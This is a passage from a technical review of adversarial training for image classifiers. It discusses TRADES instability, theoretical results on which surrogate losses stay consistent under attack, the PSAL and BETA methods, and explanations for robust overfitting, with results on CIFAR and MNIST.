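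Their experiments are better evidence. If splitting the task helps, splitting it again should help more. Wu and colleagues took the partly attacked image from the second of the ten PGD steps and replaced the single divergence with two, one from the clean image to the partly attacked one and one from there to the fully attacked image. On ResNet-18, the best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.5 percent for TRADES to 49.4 percent, and clean accuracy also rose by 0.9 points. The extra step also helps explain the limits of β. With ordinary TRADES, raising β from 9 to 21 lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points without improving robustness, whereas the divided version peaked at β = 12. In the same experiments, MART beat plain training by 4.0 points under a 100-step PGD attack but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack.

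### Runs that overstate their robustness

The divergence term can also make training go wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1, changing only the random seed. Some runs were normal, but others had a large gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack. This table gives one run of each kind, in percent.

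| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The unstable network has higher accuracy than the regular one on clean images and under PGD, but about half the true robustness. Square Attack uses no gradients and should be weaker than PGD, so its success is a sign of gradient masking. Early stopping does not prevent this problem when it selects checkpoints by PGD accuracy, because that measure favors the less robust of these two networks.

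Li and colleagues attribute the problem to how TRADES compares predictions. The attacker increases the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions and the trainer reduces it, but this divergence doesn't depend on the label. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by making its gradients useless to the attacker instead of becoming robust. Their measurements fit this explanation. In the epoch where one run became unstable, the gradient of the divergence term spiked in several batches while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. For a time the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. These results seem to conflict with the claim that TRADES is easier to optimise, at least when β is small.

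How often training is unstable depends heavily on the settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of settings and called a run unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate they tried. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven with 256 and none with 512. With β = 6, one run was unstable with batches of 128 and none with larger batches. Instability was less common on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than on CIFAR-100.

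The usual β = 6 therefore avoids most of the problem, and the AutoAttack comparisons between TRADES and plain training are unaffected because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. Gowal and colleagues left Square Attack out of their combination, but where they ran both evaluations on the same network, the results agreed to within 0.1 points. Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, and their clean accuracy dropped slightly as they did. Li and colleagues based a remedy on this recovery. They monitor how well the training attack converges and add Gaussian noise to the images when convergence becomes poor, which can correct a bad run without restarting it.

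## Losses with a proof that they track robust error

The classifier that minimizes an upper bound on robust error, such as the one behind TRADES, may not minimize the error itself. Learning theorists have worked out which losses allow this mismatch. When inputs are attacked, every convex loss does, including cross-entropy, and that finding led to new losses with better guarantees. In tests, one of them beat TRADES by less than a percentage point of robust accuracy, but the comparison did not include cross-entropy trained with the same recipe.

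### Calibration and consistency

Most of the theory concerns two classes, +1 and −1, and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. The loss φ(α) is a non-increasing function of α, the score times the label. One example is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−α)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. The loss φ is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

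A loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose average loss approaches the lowest possible value also has an error that approaches the lowest possible value. Calibration is the same property at a single input. Let η be the probability that the input x has label +1. A score α at x then costs, on average,

$$C(\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

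The loss is calibrated if, for every x and η, scores that bring C close to its minimum also bring the chance of a mistake at x close to its minimum, which is the smaller of η and 1 − η.

Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2006 that a convex loss φ is consistent in ordinary classification exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The negative slope makes the loss calibrated, meaning that a score with the wrong sign always has an expected loss above the minimum. Suppose the probability η of the positive label is above one half. The slope of the expected loss C at zero is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative, so a small positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Because C is convex, every negative score has a higher expected loss than a score of zero. A score with the wrong sign therefore has an expected loss of at least φ(0), and the best score has strictly less. With η =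 0.7 and the logistic loss, the best score is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, with an expected loss of 0.611, whereas any score of zero or below has an expected loss of at least 0.693. A classifier whose expected loss is within 0.08 of the minimum must therefore predict the more likely label.

Consistency follows because an ordinary classifier can choose its score at each input without affecting its loss at any other, so minimising the average loss means minimising C separately at every input. The one case that needs care is a tie, η = 1/2, where the best logistic score is zero and a nearly optimal score may have either sign. This does no harm without an attacker, since both predictions are wrong half the time.

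### A score that flips inside the allowed set

Ties between labels do cause problems under attack. If a single input x has two equally likely labels and an attacker can move it anywhere within a ball of radius ε, a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball is wrong half the time. No classifier does better, so the lowest possible robust error is 1/2.

Now suppose a classifier's score is +1/n at x and −1/n everywhere else in the ball. If the true label is +1, the attacker moves x slightly, which makes the score negative. If the label is −1, the classifier is already wrong at x. Its robust error is therefore 1, and its worst-case loss is φ(−1/n) for either label. With the logistic loss, that is 0.744 for n = 10 and 0.698 for n = 100, and it approaches log 2 ≈ 0.693 as n grows.

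No classifier has a lower average loss than that limit. For any score α at x, the average worst-case loss is at least ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), which by convexity is at least φ(0) = log 2. The sequence therefore approaches the minimum logistic loss while its robust error stays at 1, twice the best possible value. A constant score close to zero has nearly the same loss but half the robust error.

The argument also works with more than one input. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) spread both classes evenly over a ball of radius R and set ε = 2R, so that the attacker can move any input to any other. The same sequence of scores then gives the same result. The sudden flip at one point can also be replaced by any smooth function that takes both signs inside every input's allowed set, divided by n.

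### From linear classifiers to an exact condition

In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) proved an early version of the negative result that applies only to linear classifiers. They showed that no convex loss is calibrated when the weight vector has length 1 and the attacker has an L2 limit γ. This attacker can lower the score of the correct label by γ, so the robust 0-1 loss is 1 whenever the score times the label is at most γ. When the two labels are almost equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near zero, where the attacker succeeds against either label.

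Some non-convex losses provably track robust error. One is the shifted ramp, which falls in a straight line between two flat stretches. In a toy example, the best linear classifier under this loss left 1.2 percent of inputs within reach of an attack, compared with 10.4 percent under a convex loss, the shifted hinge. The hinge classifier made fewer mistakes on unaltered inputs.

The original paper by Bao and colleagues also claimed that calibration guarantees consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) refuted this with a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum.

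The implication holds in ordinary classification when the trainer may choose any function. It can fail under attack because the loss at one input depends on the scores all around it, and neighbouring inputs may need different scores at the same point. Suppose two equally common inputs have overlapping allowed sets. The first has label +1 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Either input alone allows a robust error of 0.1, but the shared points can have only one sign, so the best achievable average over both is 0.5.

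Awasthi and colleagues extended the negative result on calibration to generalised linear models and networks with one hidden layer. They also proved that without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate loss is consistent, even for linear classifiers. In their simulations, many calibrated losses were not consistent. They did find that some losses are consistent when the trainer's set of classifiers contains one that attains the surrogate's minimum and some further conditions hold.

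In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) let the trainer use any measurable function rather than only simple models. They objected to a convention in both earlier papers, which count a score of exactly zero as a mistake for either label. Under that convention, a classifier that always outputs zero has an error of 1 on a tie, so convex losses fail even without an attacker. They instead treated zero as a prediction of +1 and proved that a loss can be calibrated under attack only if zero is not among the best scores at a tie. Every convex loss still violates this condition, and since consistency requires calibration, no convex loss is consistent under attack.

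The plain sigmoid and ramp losses also violate it, although neither is convex. Shifting them sideways fixes this. Meunier and colleagues proved that the shifted losses are calibrated and conjectured that they are also consistent.

Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture with an exact condition. For a continuous, non-increasing, non-negative loss that tends to zero for large scores, minimising the worst-case loss is consistent for every two-class distribution if and only if

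$$\inf_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\ <\ \phi(0)$$

When the two labels are equally likely, a firm guess must therefore have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. The table applies this condition to five losses.

| Loss | Cost of a score of zero at a tie | Lowest cost of any score at a tie | Consistent under attack for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−α)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
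| Hinge, max(1 − α, 0) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(α)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1, 1/(1 + exp(α − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin, 1 − α/ρ, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The flipping sequence no longer works against the last two losses. Under the ρ-margin loss, its loss stays at 1, twice the minimum, so a trainer who approaches the minimum has to abandon it. Awasthi and colleagues proved that no continuous loss is consistent when the trainer can choose only linear classifiers. Their theorem is compatible with this result because the trainer here can choose any measurable function.

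Though consistent, the ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every negative score, so it has no gradient on examples the network gets wrong under attack. Adversarial training begins with many such examples, and much of cross-entropy's appeal is that its slope is steepest on them.

### When a convex loss is consistent after all

In the counterexample both classes have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance even on unaltered inputs. Few real datasets are like that. Meunier and colleagues had already noted an exception for problems where some classifier has zero robust error. Every loss that is calibrated in ordinary classification, convex or not, is then also consistent under attack. This condition holds when the classes lie more than 2ε apart.

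An adversarial Bayes classifier is a classifier with the lowest possible robust error, and a distribution can have more than one. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) proved that, for a distribution with a probability density, a convex loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

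The term comes from a companion paper, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024). Each classifier corresponds to the set of inputs it assigns to +1. Two optimal classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also optimal. In the counterexample, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, but the flipping classifiers lie between them and have twice the error. The two optimal classifiers are therefore not equivalent, and consistency fails.

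For example, suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and +1. The best robust classifier predicts by the sign of the input. Its error is 16 percent without an attacker and 31 percent at ε = 0.5. As long as ε is below 1, half the distance between the means, this classifier is unique and the logistic loss is consistent. At ε = 1, the attacker can shift both distributions onto the same one. The inputs then give no information about the labels, and the earlier counterexample applies again. If the two distributions instead have the same mean but different standard deviations, the best robust classifier is unique for every ε.

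Even when the best ordinary classifier is unique, a small ε is not always safe. Frank cites a distribution for which no positive ε is safe, and describes the general question as open. The method for finding all optimal classifiers works only in one dimension, so nobody can check the condition directly on photographs with thousands of pixel values.

Consistency only describes the limit. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, bounded how much excess robust error can remain at a given excess loss, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. The bounds depend on the data after the attacker has moved it in the most damaging way. Suppose that at every point of this attacked data the probability of label +1 differs from one half by at least a. Then

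$$\text{excess robust error}\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*(\frac12-a)}\times\text{excess worst-case loss}$$

where C*(η) is the lowest cost of any score when label +1 has probability η. One of Frank's examples places the data on two separated intervals, with label +1 having probability 1/4 on one and 3/4 on the other. As long as ε is at most half the gap, a is 1/4, and for the logistic loss the factor comes to about 20. An excess loss of 0.01 then guarantees an excess error of at most 0.20. With a = 0.05 the factor exceeds 500, and it goes to infinity as a approaches zero. When zero robust error is possible, a simpler argument gives a factor of 1/log 2, or 1.44.

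The bound for the ρ-margin loss needs no assumption about the data. Its factor in the general theorem is 5.2, and an earlier proof specific to this loss gives a factor of 1. For convex losses without a fixed a, Frank proved a weaker bound that holds whenever the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This bound gets looser as the attacked data comes closer to a tie. It is not known whether any of these bounds is as tight as possible, or which properties of the original data keep the attacked data away from ties.

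### Bounds for the classifiers a trainer can choose

Real training searches a limited set of functions, such as all networks with one architecture. An H-consistency bound takes this into account. For a set H, it states that every h in H satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}_{0\text{-}1}(h)-\mathcal{R}^*_{0\text{-}1}(\mathcal{H})\ \le\ g\big(\mathcal{R}_{\ell}(h)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\ell}(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is an average error or loss, the star marks the lowest value within H, and g is a known increasing function. The bound, unlike consistency, applies to a network whose training stopped before reaching the minimum.

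Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved the first bounds of this kind for ordinary cross-entropy. In the simplest case, the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy. An excess cross-entropy of 0.02 therefore limits the excess error to 0.2, and halving that limit requires reducing the excess cross-entropy to a quarter of its value. For the mean absolute error, which is one minus the probability of the correct class, the bound is proportional to the excess loss but is multiplied by the number of classes. Mao and colleagues also showed that no better function g exists for cross-entropy.

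Outside the simplest case, both sides of the bound contain an extra term called the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss within H minus the average of the lowest losses reachable by treating each input alone. For the two overlapping inputs from earlier, the gap in robust error is 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4. In ordinary classification, the gap disappears if H contains every measurable function, but under attack it may remain even then. Part of the difficulty that made calibration fail therefore remains in an adversarial H-consistency bound, in a term that no one can compute for a deep network.

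Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, used such bounds to design PSAL, short for principled smooth adversarial loss. The derivation starts with a decreasing loss Φ whose value never changes by more than ν times the change in the score. If an attack lowers the score of the correct label, the worst-case loss is then at most the clean loss plus ν times the drop. For several classes, PSAL applies this to the score differences between the correct class and each of the others:

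$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\Phi\big(\Delta_{y'}(x)\big)+\nu\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\big\|\Delta(x')-\Delta(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $\Delta_{y'}(x)$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of class y′, and Δ(x) is the list of all these differences. Like TRADES, PSAL combines a loss on the clean image with a penalty for how much the model's output changes under attack. PSAL measures this change in scores, whereas TRADES measures it in probabilities.

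The strongest theorem in the paper concerns the worst-case version of a ρ-margin-type loss summed over the wrong classes. Apart from the minimizability gaps, the excess robust error is at most the excess of this loss. The theorem covers any number of classes and common sets of neural networks. Both gaps are zero when some network in the set has zero robust error and a further condition on the loss holds.

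PSAL itself has a weaker guarantee. It compares a network's PSAL loss with the lowest value of the ρ-margin-type loss, which can be lower than any value the PSAL loss can reach. If that lowest value is zero, the guarantee reduces to an upper bound on robust error by the PSAL loss. Adversarial cross-entropy divided by log 2 is also an upper bound on robust error. In this favourable case, the theory gives PSAL no clear advantage over the simple baseline, because an unrestricted trainer could also rely on cross-entropy being consistent.

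The experiments depart further from the theorem by squaring the norm in the penalty. Awasthi and colleagues justify this with an equivalence that holds for convex problems, but training a deep network is not a convex problem. Squaring reduces the penalty when the norm is below 1. For example, with two classes, ν = 1 and Φ(t) = log₂(1 + exp(−t)), an attack that lowers the score difference from 0.5 to −0.01 gives an original loss of 0.68 + 0.51 = 1.19. The squared version gives 0.68 + 0.26 = 0.94, which is below the robust error of 1 on this example, since the attack succeeds. At this setting, the loss used in the experiments is therefore not an upper bound on robust error.

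The paper also proves that TRADES is not H-consistent, even in a problem where zero robust error is possible. The proof uses linear classifiers with weights of length 1 on inputs of length at most 1, so no score can exceed 1 and the logistic loss cannot fall below 0.31. A deep network can scale its scores up, so the counterexample doesn't directly apply to it.

### Tests against TRADES

Awasthi and colleagues compared PSAL with TRADES on three datasets at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, without extra or generated images. They trained both methods with the recipe of Gowal and colleagues, using weight averaging and early stopping on 1,024 held-out images. Each figure in the table is a percentage of test images, averaged over three runs.

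| Data and Wide ResNet depth | Clean, TRADES | Clean, PSAL | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, PSAL | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 84.33 | 86.07 | 55.19 | 55.66 | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 34 layers | 85.21 | 86.71 | 56.70 | 57.13 | +0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | 85.34 | 86.63 | 57.05 | 57.46 | +0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, 70 layers | 60.56 | 62.25 | 29.93 | 30.63 | +0.70 |
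| SVHN, 34 layers | 93.03 | 94.31 | 57.84 | 58.08 | +0.24 |

PSAL was ahead in every row, by 0.2 to 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 to 1.7 points of clean accuracy. The standard deviations for robust accuracy were 0.10 to 0.23 points. With three runs per method, the SVHN gain could be due to chance, but the others probably are not. A 40-step PGD attack on the margin showed larger gains of 1.1 to 2.7 points, but more than half of each gain disappeared under AutoAttack.

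The gain in clean accuracy is more useful than the gain in robustness, since PSAL recovers about as much clean accuracy as TRADES usually loses, without reducing robustness. It is uncertain how much of this comes from the theory, because Awasthi and colleagues used different ρ, ν and Φ on CIFAR-100 than on the other two datasets, while TRADES was run with the settings of Gowal and colleagues. The robust gains on CIFAR-10 are also smaller than the 0.9 points that Gowal and colleagues obtained by changing only the attack in TRADES training.

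Mao and colleagues built a second family, the smooth adversarial comp-sum losses, in the same way, and their algorithm ADV-COMP-SUM uses it. A comp-sum loss applies an increasing function to a sum over the wrong classes, and cross-entropy is the case where that function is a logarithm. They add a smooth term for the attack and prove H-consistency bounds for the resulting losses. They report that ADV-COMP-SUM has higher robust accuracy and substantially higher clean accuracy than TRADES on the same three datasets.

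The PSAL comparison has no cross-entropy baseline trained with the same recipe. Its results table does include a network from Rice and colleagues, trained on adversarial cross-entropy, that scored 53.42 percent under AutoAttack. PSAL scored 3.7 points higher with a network of the same size, but some of that gap may come from weight averaging, which is part of the PSAL recipe and alone added 1.4 points to plain training in experiments by Gowal and colleagues. TRADES beat cross-entropy by 1.1 points under one recipe, and PSAL beat TRADES by 0.4 or 0.5 points under another. Adding these gaps suggests that PSAL leads cross-entropy by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, but this is only a rough guess because the recipes differ.

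### How close training comes to the lowest possible loss

Consistency matters when a network nearly minimises its surrogate loss. Lower bounds on adversarial cross-entropy can help determine whether adversarial training achieves this.

Such bounds exist because an attacker can make inputs from different classes coincide. Suppose two equally common training images have different labels and lie within 2ε of each other. The attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. If the network gives the first label probability p there, it can give the second at most 1 − p, so the average cross-entropy on the pair is at least log 2 for any network. For a whole two-class distribution, Frank and Niles-Weed use a duality theorem, which says that the lowest worst-case loss any classifier can reach equals the highest loss an attacker can force by moving the data first and then letting the trainer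 fit a classifier to the moved data.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) compares bounds of this kind with the worst-case loss of trained networks on their own training data, estimated using AutoAttack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, adversarial training at ε = 5.0 reached a cross-entropy of 0.45 with an 18-layer network and 0.42 with a 101-layer one, both close to the optimum. More than 15 attempts at changing the activation function did not help noticeably, but replacing the hard labels with probabilities lowered the loss significantly. TRADES did worse than plain adversarial training here, contrary to earlier results at smaller ε.

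On CIFAR-10 the gap between the trained networks and the optimum was far larger, even at moderate ε. The true gaps are at least as large as the measured ones, because an attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss. The 2021 results show that the networks were far from the minimum of cross-entropy itself, so minimising the wrong loss cannot be the only cause of the similar gap that earlier work had found in robust 0-1 error. A consistent loss could therefore correct only part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10.

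## Giving the attacker and the defender different objectives

Robey and colleagues train the network with cross-entropy but give the attacker a different objective, because an attacker who maximises cross-entropy may choose a change that doesn't cause a misclassification even when another change would. This objective clearly makes attacks better at measuring robustness, but it improves training less. Networks trained with it have higher clean accuracy and stay robust late in training, but at their best checkpoints they are only about as robust as networks from ordinary PGD training, which takes roughly an eighth of the computation.

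### When the highest loss is not an error

Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the 0-1 error, so the trainer can safely minimise it. But an attacker who maximises it can reach the highest possible value without causing a mistake. Robey and colleagues conclude that the trainer and the attacker need different objectives. The contest is then no longer zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is not always the other's loss.

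An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an input that the network misclassifies. For example, say there are ten classes and the attacker can bring about either of two predictions. In the first, the correct class has probability 0.11, another class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The loss is −log 0.11 = 2.21, but the network is still right because the correct class is the most likely one. In the second, the correct class has probability 0.49 and another class has 0.51. The network is now wrong, but the loss is only −log 0.49 = 0.71, so the attacker chooses the first prediction and misses the error. More classes make this worse, because a nearly uniform prediction over K classes has a loss of about log K.

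An actual classifier can behave this way too, as another example from the same paper shows. A linear classifier gives the input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for three classes, of which the first is correct. At (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0. If an attack can move the input by at most 0.8 in L2 distance, the highest cross-entropy it can reach is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still right. Moving to (0.57, −0.43) instead gives a lower cross-entropy of 0.92, but the classifier is now wrong, because the third class scores 0.57 and the correct class 0.43.

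This can't happen with two classes, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin and falls as the margin grows. The same change therefore maximizes cross-entropy and minimizes the margin. With more classes, the attacker can fail this way only if it pushes the probability of the correct class below one half but leaves that class more likely than any other.

Robey and colleagues also claim that training on such attacks does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. That is too strong if the attacker finds the exact maximum, because adversarial cross-entropy then still bounds the robust error from above. What the corrected attack offers is a tighter bound:

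$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \frac{\text{cross-entropy at the smallest margin}}{\log 2}\ \le\ \frac{\text{highest cross-entropy}}{\log 2}$$

In the ten-class example, the three terms are 1, 1.03 and 3.18. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) defends the standard losses on different grounds. It shows that convex losses cause no problem under attack with a suitable decision threshold, and that adversarial training can reach the lowest possible robust test error under idealised conditions.

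### One attack for each wrong class

The corrected problem has two levels. The trainer minimises cross-entropy ℓ at the change δ* that the attacker finds by a different criterion:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big),\qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

The bracketed term is the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the correct class y, and its largest value over j is the negative of the margin. The resulting attack is called BETA (Best Targeted Attack). In BETA training, one update on one image works as follows.

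1. Choose a separate starting change for each wrong class.
2. For each class, take gradient steps that raise its score relative to the correct one, and project back onto the allowed set after every step.
3. Keep the change that produces the largest gap and discard the rest.
4. Compute cross-entropy on the image with that change and update the weights.

Robey and colleagues prove that the exact solution to the attacker's problem is an adversarial example whenever one exists. This follows because a network misclassifies an input exactly when some wrong class outscores the correct one. The result holds for any network, but it assumes the attacker finds a global maximum over all allowed changes. Gradient steps on a deep network may stop at a local maximum, where the guarantee no longer applies.

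*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed attacking each class separately for evaluation, and proved that this finds the worst case if the network is linear within the allowed set. Robey and colleagues describe their own result as more general because it holds for nonlinear networks. But the 2019 theorem shows that the search succeeds under a strong assumption about the network, while the later theorem shows only that a successful search would find the worst case.

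The 2019 paper also explains why a single attack on the margin, the gap between the best rival class and the correct one, can fail. Suppose the input is one number, there are three classes, and the attacker can reach only one wrong class, at one end of the allowed interval. If the margin rises towards both ends, an attack from a random start climbs towards the end with no misclassification half the time, so two random starts succeed with probability 75 percent. Two attacks, one aimed at each wrong class, always succeed.

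With equal computation, the class-by-class attack lowered the measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues from 44.51 percent under ordinary PGD to 44.05 percent, and that of the TRADES network from 53.70 to 53.07 percent. On MNIST, ordinary PGD did slightly better. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to the MNIST network being far from linear around its inputs. Ordinary PGD could use whichever of cross-entropy and the margin worked better, and they found little difference between the two on most models, so the gain on CIFAR-10 came from searching class by class.

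### What BETA training gains and costs

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and chose the checkpoint that performed best on held-out images. The table gives percentages of test images. APGD is the adaptive version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

| Training method | Steps | Clean, best checkpoint | APGD, best checkpoint | APGD, last checkpoint |
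|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 83.71 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.64 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART | 10 | 78.80 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA | 5 | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA | 10 | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA | 20 | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

With ten steps and early stopping, PGD and BETA training have nearly the same robust accuracy, and BETA's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. Without early stopping, BETA is 1.5 points more robust. Training BETA with twenty steps adds about another point of robustness but removes its advantage in clean accuracy. The table has no PGD row with twenty steps, so it doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the longer attack. It also has no AutoAttack results for these networks. It gives no spread over repeated runs, and differences of a point could partly be chance.

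BETA's lead over PGD training at the last checkpoint is probably larger than it appears in the APGD column. A plain 40-step PGD attack reduced the last PGD-trained network's accuracy to 39.45 percent, below the 42.62 percent under APGD, which is supposed to be the stronger attack. The network's true robust accuracy can't exceed the lower figure. For the last ten-step BETA network, the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks was 44.12 percent.

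BETA takes a lot of computation because it runs nine attacks on every image. With ten-step attacks, each update needs 9 × 10 + 1 = 91 forward and backward passes per image, about eight times the 11 needed for ten-step PGD training. BETA also needs a few forward passes to compare the nine results. With twenty steps, the 91 passes become 181. A large graphics processor can save some time by running the nine attacks in parallel, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses far more resources than PGD or TRADES.

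### The link to robust overfitting

BETA training shows almost no robust overfitting. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD fell by 0.2 points between the best and last checkpoints in the ten-step run, compared with 6.5 points for PGD training. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong attack loss causes robust overfitting and that a correct formulation is enough to cure it.

However, BETA both changes the attacker's objective and does nine times as much search as PGD training. A fair control would be PGD training with nine random starts per image, keeping the attack with the highest loss. A two-class problem would be another good test, because the two attack objectives agree there. If a mismatch between them causes the overfitting, PGD training on two classes should not overfit in this way. The published comparison does not include either test.

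Some of the paper's own figures also count against the explanation. If the PGD-trained network had overfitted by exploiting errors that a cross-entropy attack misses, an attack on the margin should find many more errors than PGD late in training. BETA, which attacks the margin, did find more errors at the best checkpoint, where accuracy was 43.6 percent under ten-step BETA and 46.7 percent under ten-step PGD. But at the last checkpoint it found slightly fewer, with accuracy at 40.2 percent under BETA and 39.9 percent under PGD. These results are on test images, and the odd APGD score for the same network is a reason not to rely on them too heavily. Still, they look more like a general loss of robustness on new images than a weakness that only the margin attack exposes.

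Other explanations concern the training data and how the network fits it. Dong and colleagues studied memorisation in adversarial training in 2022, and *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) considers the role of hard examples. These explanations fit well with Rice and colleagues' finding that extra images helped more than any other remedy they tried. Robey and colleagues object that earlier work on robust overfitting offers heuristics without identifying a basic flaw in adversarial training. That is a fair criticism of the remedies, but it doesn't rule out the proposed causes. BETA may well prevent robust overfitting for a reason other than the one its theory gives.

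### The reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), corrected the attacker's objective in another way. For two classes, let z be the score times the label. The trainer minimises the logistic loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), as usual, and the attacker maximises its reflection about the origin:

$$\ell_-(z)=-\ell(-z)=-\log(1+e^{z})$$

This is a loose lower bound on the 0-1 error, because it is always negative. Both losses fall as z rises, so they have the same exact worst case, but the reflected loss is steeper than the logistic loss by a factor of $e^z$, about 148 when z = 5. On an input the network classifies confidently, the logistic loss is almost flat, so an attack that follows its raw gradient barely moves, while the reflected loss still has a large gradient.

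The reflected loss is also concave. Mianjy and Arora used this to prove that, for networks with one hidden layer and L2 attacks, PGD on the reflected loss comes close to the worst case in a limited number of steps, provided that some allowed change fools the network by a sufficient margin. They then showed that the whole training procedure reaches low robust error if a straight boundary separates the classes by more than the attack size. BETA has no guarantee of this kind, but the conditions are narrow, and Mianjy and Arora point out that such data can be classified without a neural network.

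The experiments on telling handwritten 0s from 1s match the calculation about gradients. A one-step attack that uses only the gradient's sign gave identical results with both losses, because the sign is the same for both. Under an L2 attack, where the size of the gradient matters, an ordinary network's error was 0.3 percent with the logistic loss and 25.6 percent with the reflected one. Training on the reflected L2 attack lowered the error under that attack from 3.4 to 0.8 percent.

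With more than two classes, the attacker must choose which wrong class to promote. Mianjy and Arora target the most likely one, which takes hardly more computation than ordinary PGD, but they give an example in which this fails. A linear classifier gives three classes the scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the input is (1, 0), and the L2 limit is 0.3. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the attacker targets the second class, which cannot overtake the first within that limit. Raising x₂ to 0.3 would give the third class a score of 3. BETA finds this error because it targets every wrong class.

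On CIFAR-10 the reflected loss made no significant difference to training. With an attack size of 8/255 and 32 attack steps, robust accuracy was 48.94 percent with ordinary PGD training and 48.83 percent with the reflected version, and clean accuracy was about 78 percent for both. Results were similar across four attack sizes and several numbers of steps. The test attack was PGD rather than AutoAttack, so it could have missed a small difference. The runs also lasted only 20 epochs, which is too short to learn much about robust overfitting.

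### Measuring robustness and training for it

The choice of attack loss matters more when the aim is to measure robustness. Robey and colleagues ran BETA with 30 steps on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks. Its estimates differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 points, and it ran about five times as fast on average. But with the same 30 steps, AutoAttack's class-by-class attack, APGD on the ratio loss, was as strong as BETA or slightly stronger on every network. BETA's advantage as a test is that it reaches similar estimates with a standard optimiser and no special rules for step sizes or restarts.

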